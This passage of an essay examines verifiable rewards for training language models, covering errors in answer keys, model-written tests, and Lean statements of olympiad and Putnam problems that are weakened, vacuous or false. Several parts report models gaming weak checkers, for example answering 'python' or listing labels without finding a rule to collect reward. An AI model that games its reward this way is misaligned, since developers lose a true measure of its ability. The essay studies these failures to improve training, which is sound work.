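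DeepSeek-R1's judgment comes from answer keys that people compiled and from a large collection of web text. DeepSeek-AI noticed that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so a label that DeepSeek-R1 has approved may partly reflect those models' output.

Models can also write tests. For the programming problems in its fine-tuning data, DeepSeek-AI had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generate test cases for 7,655 contest problems. It discarded test cases that known correct submissions failed and selected ones that exposed known wrong submissions, so earlier verdicts on contest submissions determined which test cases were kept. This check matters because model-written tests can reject correct solutions. Gupta and Joshi report from Rajan's audit that when a language model wrote tests to repair weak suites, 61.9% of the repairs were defective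 and rejected the reference solution.

### Perfect proofs of the wrong theorem

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program at its core, checks every step of a proof. This removes DeepSeek-AI's reason for leaving out proofs, but someone must first translate the problem into Lean, and the kernel can't check whether the translation matches the original.

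Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five sets of Lean problems, including one that contains the 1983 olympiad problem. Several releases of that set state only the inequality, so a model can get full credit for half of the problem. A version from the company Harmonic adds that the expression is zero exactly when $a=b$ and $b=c$. This restores the missing half but also gives away the answer, so the model only has to prove it. Whoever writes the question this way must already know the answer.

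*Maestro* (2026), a report on a system of coordinated AI agents that write Lean proofs, describes 22 more faulty statements in five other benchmarks. The system disproved each one, and Lean accepted the disproofs. The table gives five examples from the two papers.

| Problem | What went wrong in Lean | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 Olympiad, problem 6 | Asks for a formula linking successive values, when the problem asks for one particular value | Incomplete |
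| 2011 Olympiad shortlist, C6 | Sets a condition that nothing can meet | Provable without solving the problem |
| 1991 Asian Pacific Olympiad, problem 2 | Allows the 997 points to coincide | False |
| FormalMath 5164 | Uses a subtraction that stops at zero | False |
| 2017 Putnam competition, B3 | Reads f(1/2) as f(1)/2 | False |

The shortlist problem concerns an infinite repeating word and its shortest period, $N$. The Lean version required that no number smaller than $N$ be a period, but it did not exclude zero. Every word matches itself when shifted by zero places, so no word meets the condition. The theorem is therefore true regardless of its conclusion, and a model could prove it without solving the original problem.

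The FormalMath problem compares the set of numbers of the form $a^2+1$ with the set of numbers of the form $b^2-4b+5$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive whole numbers. Every number in the first set is also in the second. But in Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so $b=1$ gives 5 instead of 2. The number 2 is then in the first set but not the second, so the correct claim becomes false in Lean.

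The Putnam problem defines a function by $f(x) = \sum c_n x^n$, where each $c_n$ is 0 or 1. It asks for a proof that if $f(2/3) = 3/2$, then $f(1/2)$ is irrational. The Lean version left out a pair of brackets, so its claim is about half of $f(1)$, which is half the sum of the coefficients. That sum must be infinite, because a finite sum of powers of 2/3 is a whole number divided by a power of 3 and can't equal 3/2. Lean assigns the value 0 to an infinite sum like this, so the Lean claim is false, because half of 0 is rational.

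False statements and weakened ones should affect training differently. A false statement gives no training signal, because no response can prove it. If a statement is weaker than the original, the model earns rewards for proving something nobody meant to ask. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found both effects in test scores. Two provers solved none of 20 faulty statements. After the team corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Repairing weakened statements in another set lowered the provers' scores.

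The audit produced 4,833 warnings across 10,318 statements, but these counts don't give an error rate, because they include several copies of the same benchmarks and many warnings flag only a possible problem, such as a division that might be by zero. The checkers proved that something was wrong in 398 cases. In half of those, the builders of a single set had entered the statement as an axiom. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so a model could "prove" the statement by citing it.

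Translations are hard to judge, and the audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues seems to contain a mistake. They criticize a Lean version of a linear algebra exercise for omitting the condition that the vector space $V$ is finite-dimensional, and claim that the result can fail without it. The exercise asks for a subspace $U$ that shares only zero with the null space of a linear map and has the same image as the whole space. Such a subspace exists in any vector space, given the axiom of choice, which Lean's mathematical library uses. The Lean statement is therefore true, though more general than the exercise.

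Language models can help find mismatches but can't yet reliably confirm them. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 flagged 91% of the mismatches, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Ammanamanchi and colleagues leave the final decision to people.

A formal disproof can settle some disputes without relying on anyone's authority. After Maestro disproved two statements in arXivLean, the benchmark's maintainers removed both. One was already wrong in the research paper it came from. But this method works only for false statements. A weakened theorem is still true, so someone has to compare it with the original. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite problem 124 from a database of the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. Harmonic's system Aristotle proved a weaker version than Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed the difference until the proof turned out to be trivial.

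### The case that verifiable rewards remove the rater

A program that tests whether two numbers are equal doesn't score length, confidence or flattery, so a model can't use them to raise its reward, as it can with a person or a reward model. DeepSeek-AI cites reward hacking and the computing power needed for repeated retraining as drawbacks of reward models.

The errors in an answer key are already there when the key is written, so anyone can look for them before training, correct them and publish the corrections for later users. Preferences are harder to audit, because two raters who disagree about which essay is better may both have good reasons.

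Rules that check only the final answer also let a model find its own method. DeepSeek-AI argues that training on human-written solutions limits a model to the quality of its examples and can pass on human biases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions, and by the end of training it scored higher on AIME 2024 than the average human competitor.

### The case that judgment has moved

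Someone who writes an answer key judges every future response without seeing them, whereas a rater judges one response at a time. In Zhu and Kang's mathematics runs, the model answered each question 16 times in each of three passes through the data, so one label decided 48 rewards. If 48 people had scored those responses separately, some of their mistakes would probably have cancelled out.

Fewer people make these decisions, and their mistakes can spread further. Albalak et al. and Chen et al. both drew on NuminaMath, so a mistake in one of its solutions can reach models that unrelated teams train.

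Developers also build their own preferences into the rules, and these shape the training even though no one rates the responses. DeepSeek-AI found that its model mixed languages while reasoning, so it added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. This slightly reduced the model's performance, but the team kept the reward because it made the reasoning easier for people to read.

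The argument that verifiable rewards remove the human rater is weakest where it assumes that an answer key needs only one audit. An audit can miss a second valid answer until a model produces it, just as nobody noticed the weakened Erdős problem until a system proved it. Audits also go out of date. Lean and its library change often, and a statement written for one version may fail or change its meaning in another. At least five versions of the olympiad set miniF2F are in use, some with corrections that others lack, and papers often don't say which one they used.

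People choose the questions for verifiable rewards and decide what counts as a correct answer, but training on preferences also requires someone to choose the questions and explain to raters what a good answer is. Verifiable rewards replace many judgments about responses with one decision about each question's reference answer. This works well when the answer is a fact that other people can check, but less well when a question has several reasonable readings, because a fixed key rejects unexpected good answers that a rater could accept.

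### Can people train a model to do what they cannot?

DeepSeek-AI expects training with verifiable rewards to work on any task that a verifier can evaluate effectively, "regardless of its complexity for humans". How far this holds depends on where the verifier gets its information.

If the checker compares a response with a stored answer, a person or a program must have found that answer first. The model can still surpass that person or program in some respects, by becoming faster or more reliable, and it may apply what it learns to new questions. Chen and colleagues trained only on questions that DeepSeek-R1 had solved, yet their 14-billion-parameter model rose from 50.2% to 67.4% on AIME 2025 after the mathematics stage alone. They also report that the trained model solved more problems than the starting model, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem.

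No one can write a trustworthy answer key for questions that nobody can yet answer, and the corrections to FrontierMath suggest that keys become less reliable well before questions get that hard. Filters like the one Chen and colleagues used also remove the questions that even a strong model can't solve. Answer keys can therefore train a model to outperform most people, but it is harder to see how they could directly reward a discovery that no one has made.

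The case that no human rater is involved is strongest for problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check them by multiplying 83 by 97. The checker doesn't need to store either factor, only to confirm that the model's answer is a whole number greater than 1 and less than 8,051 that divides 8,051 exactly. The same rule could reward a correct factor of a much larger number that nobody has factored yet.

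Human judgment enters when a developer writes the rule that gives the reward. If the developer forgets to exclude 1, the answer "1" earns a reward on every question, just as writing "python" did in the arithmetic experiments. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar failure on puzzles in which models had to work out a general rule from labelled examples. The checker tested only whether the labels were correct, and trained models learned to list the labels without finding a rule. One model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. A stricter checker removed most of the gap between the reward and real success.

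Formal proof extends this approach to any theorem that someone can state in Lean. A mathematician who could never have found a proof can rely on the kernel to check it, and only needs to read the statement. Reading the statement is a much smaller job, but it gets harder as the mathematics becomes less familiar. The trivial proof of the Erdős problem was a clue that the statement was wrong, but a long proof of a slightly wrong theorem might give no such clue. Having a model translate the statement doesn't remove the problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates answers into formal statements and then proves them, with a precision of 84.5%, so roughly one in six of the answers it approves is wrong.

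Many tasks have neither a known answer nor a simple test, so developers may use another model as a judge. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of a judge that worked without reference answers. As the model writing the responses became stronger, the share of wrong responses that the judge rejected fell from 68% to 17%. The judge also rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. The study didn't use the judge in training, but a judge that fails in this way would give the least reliable rewards on the hardest problems, where people most need help.
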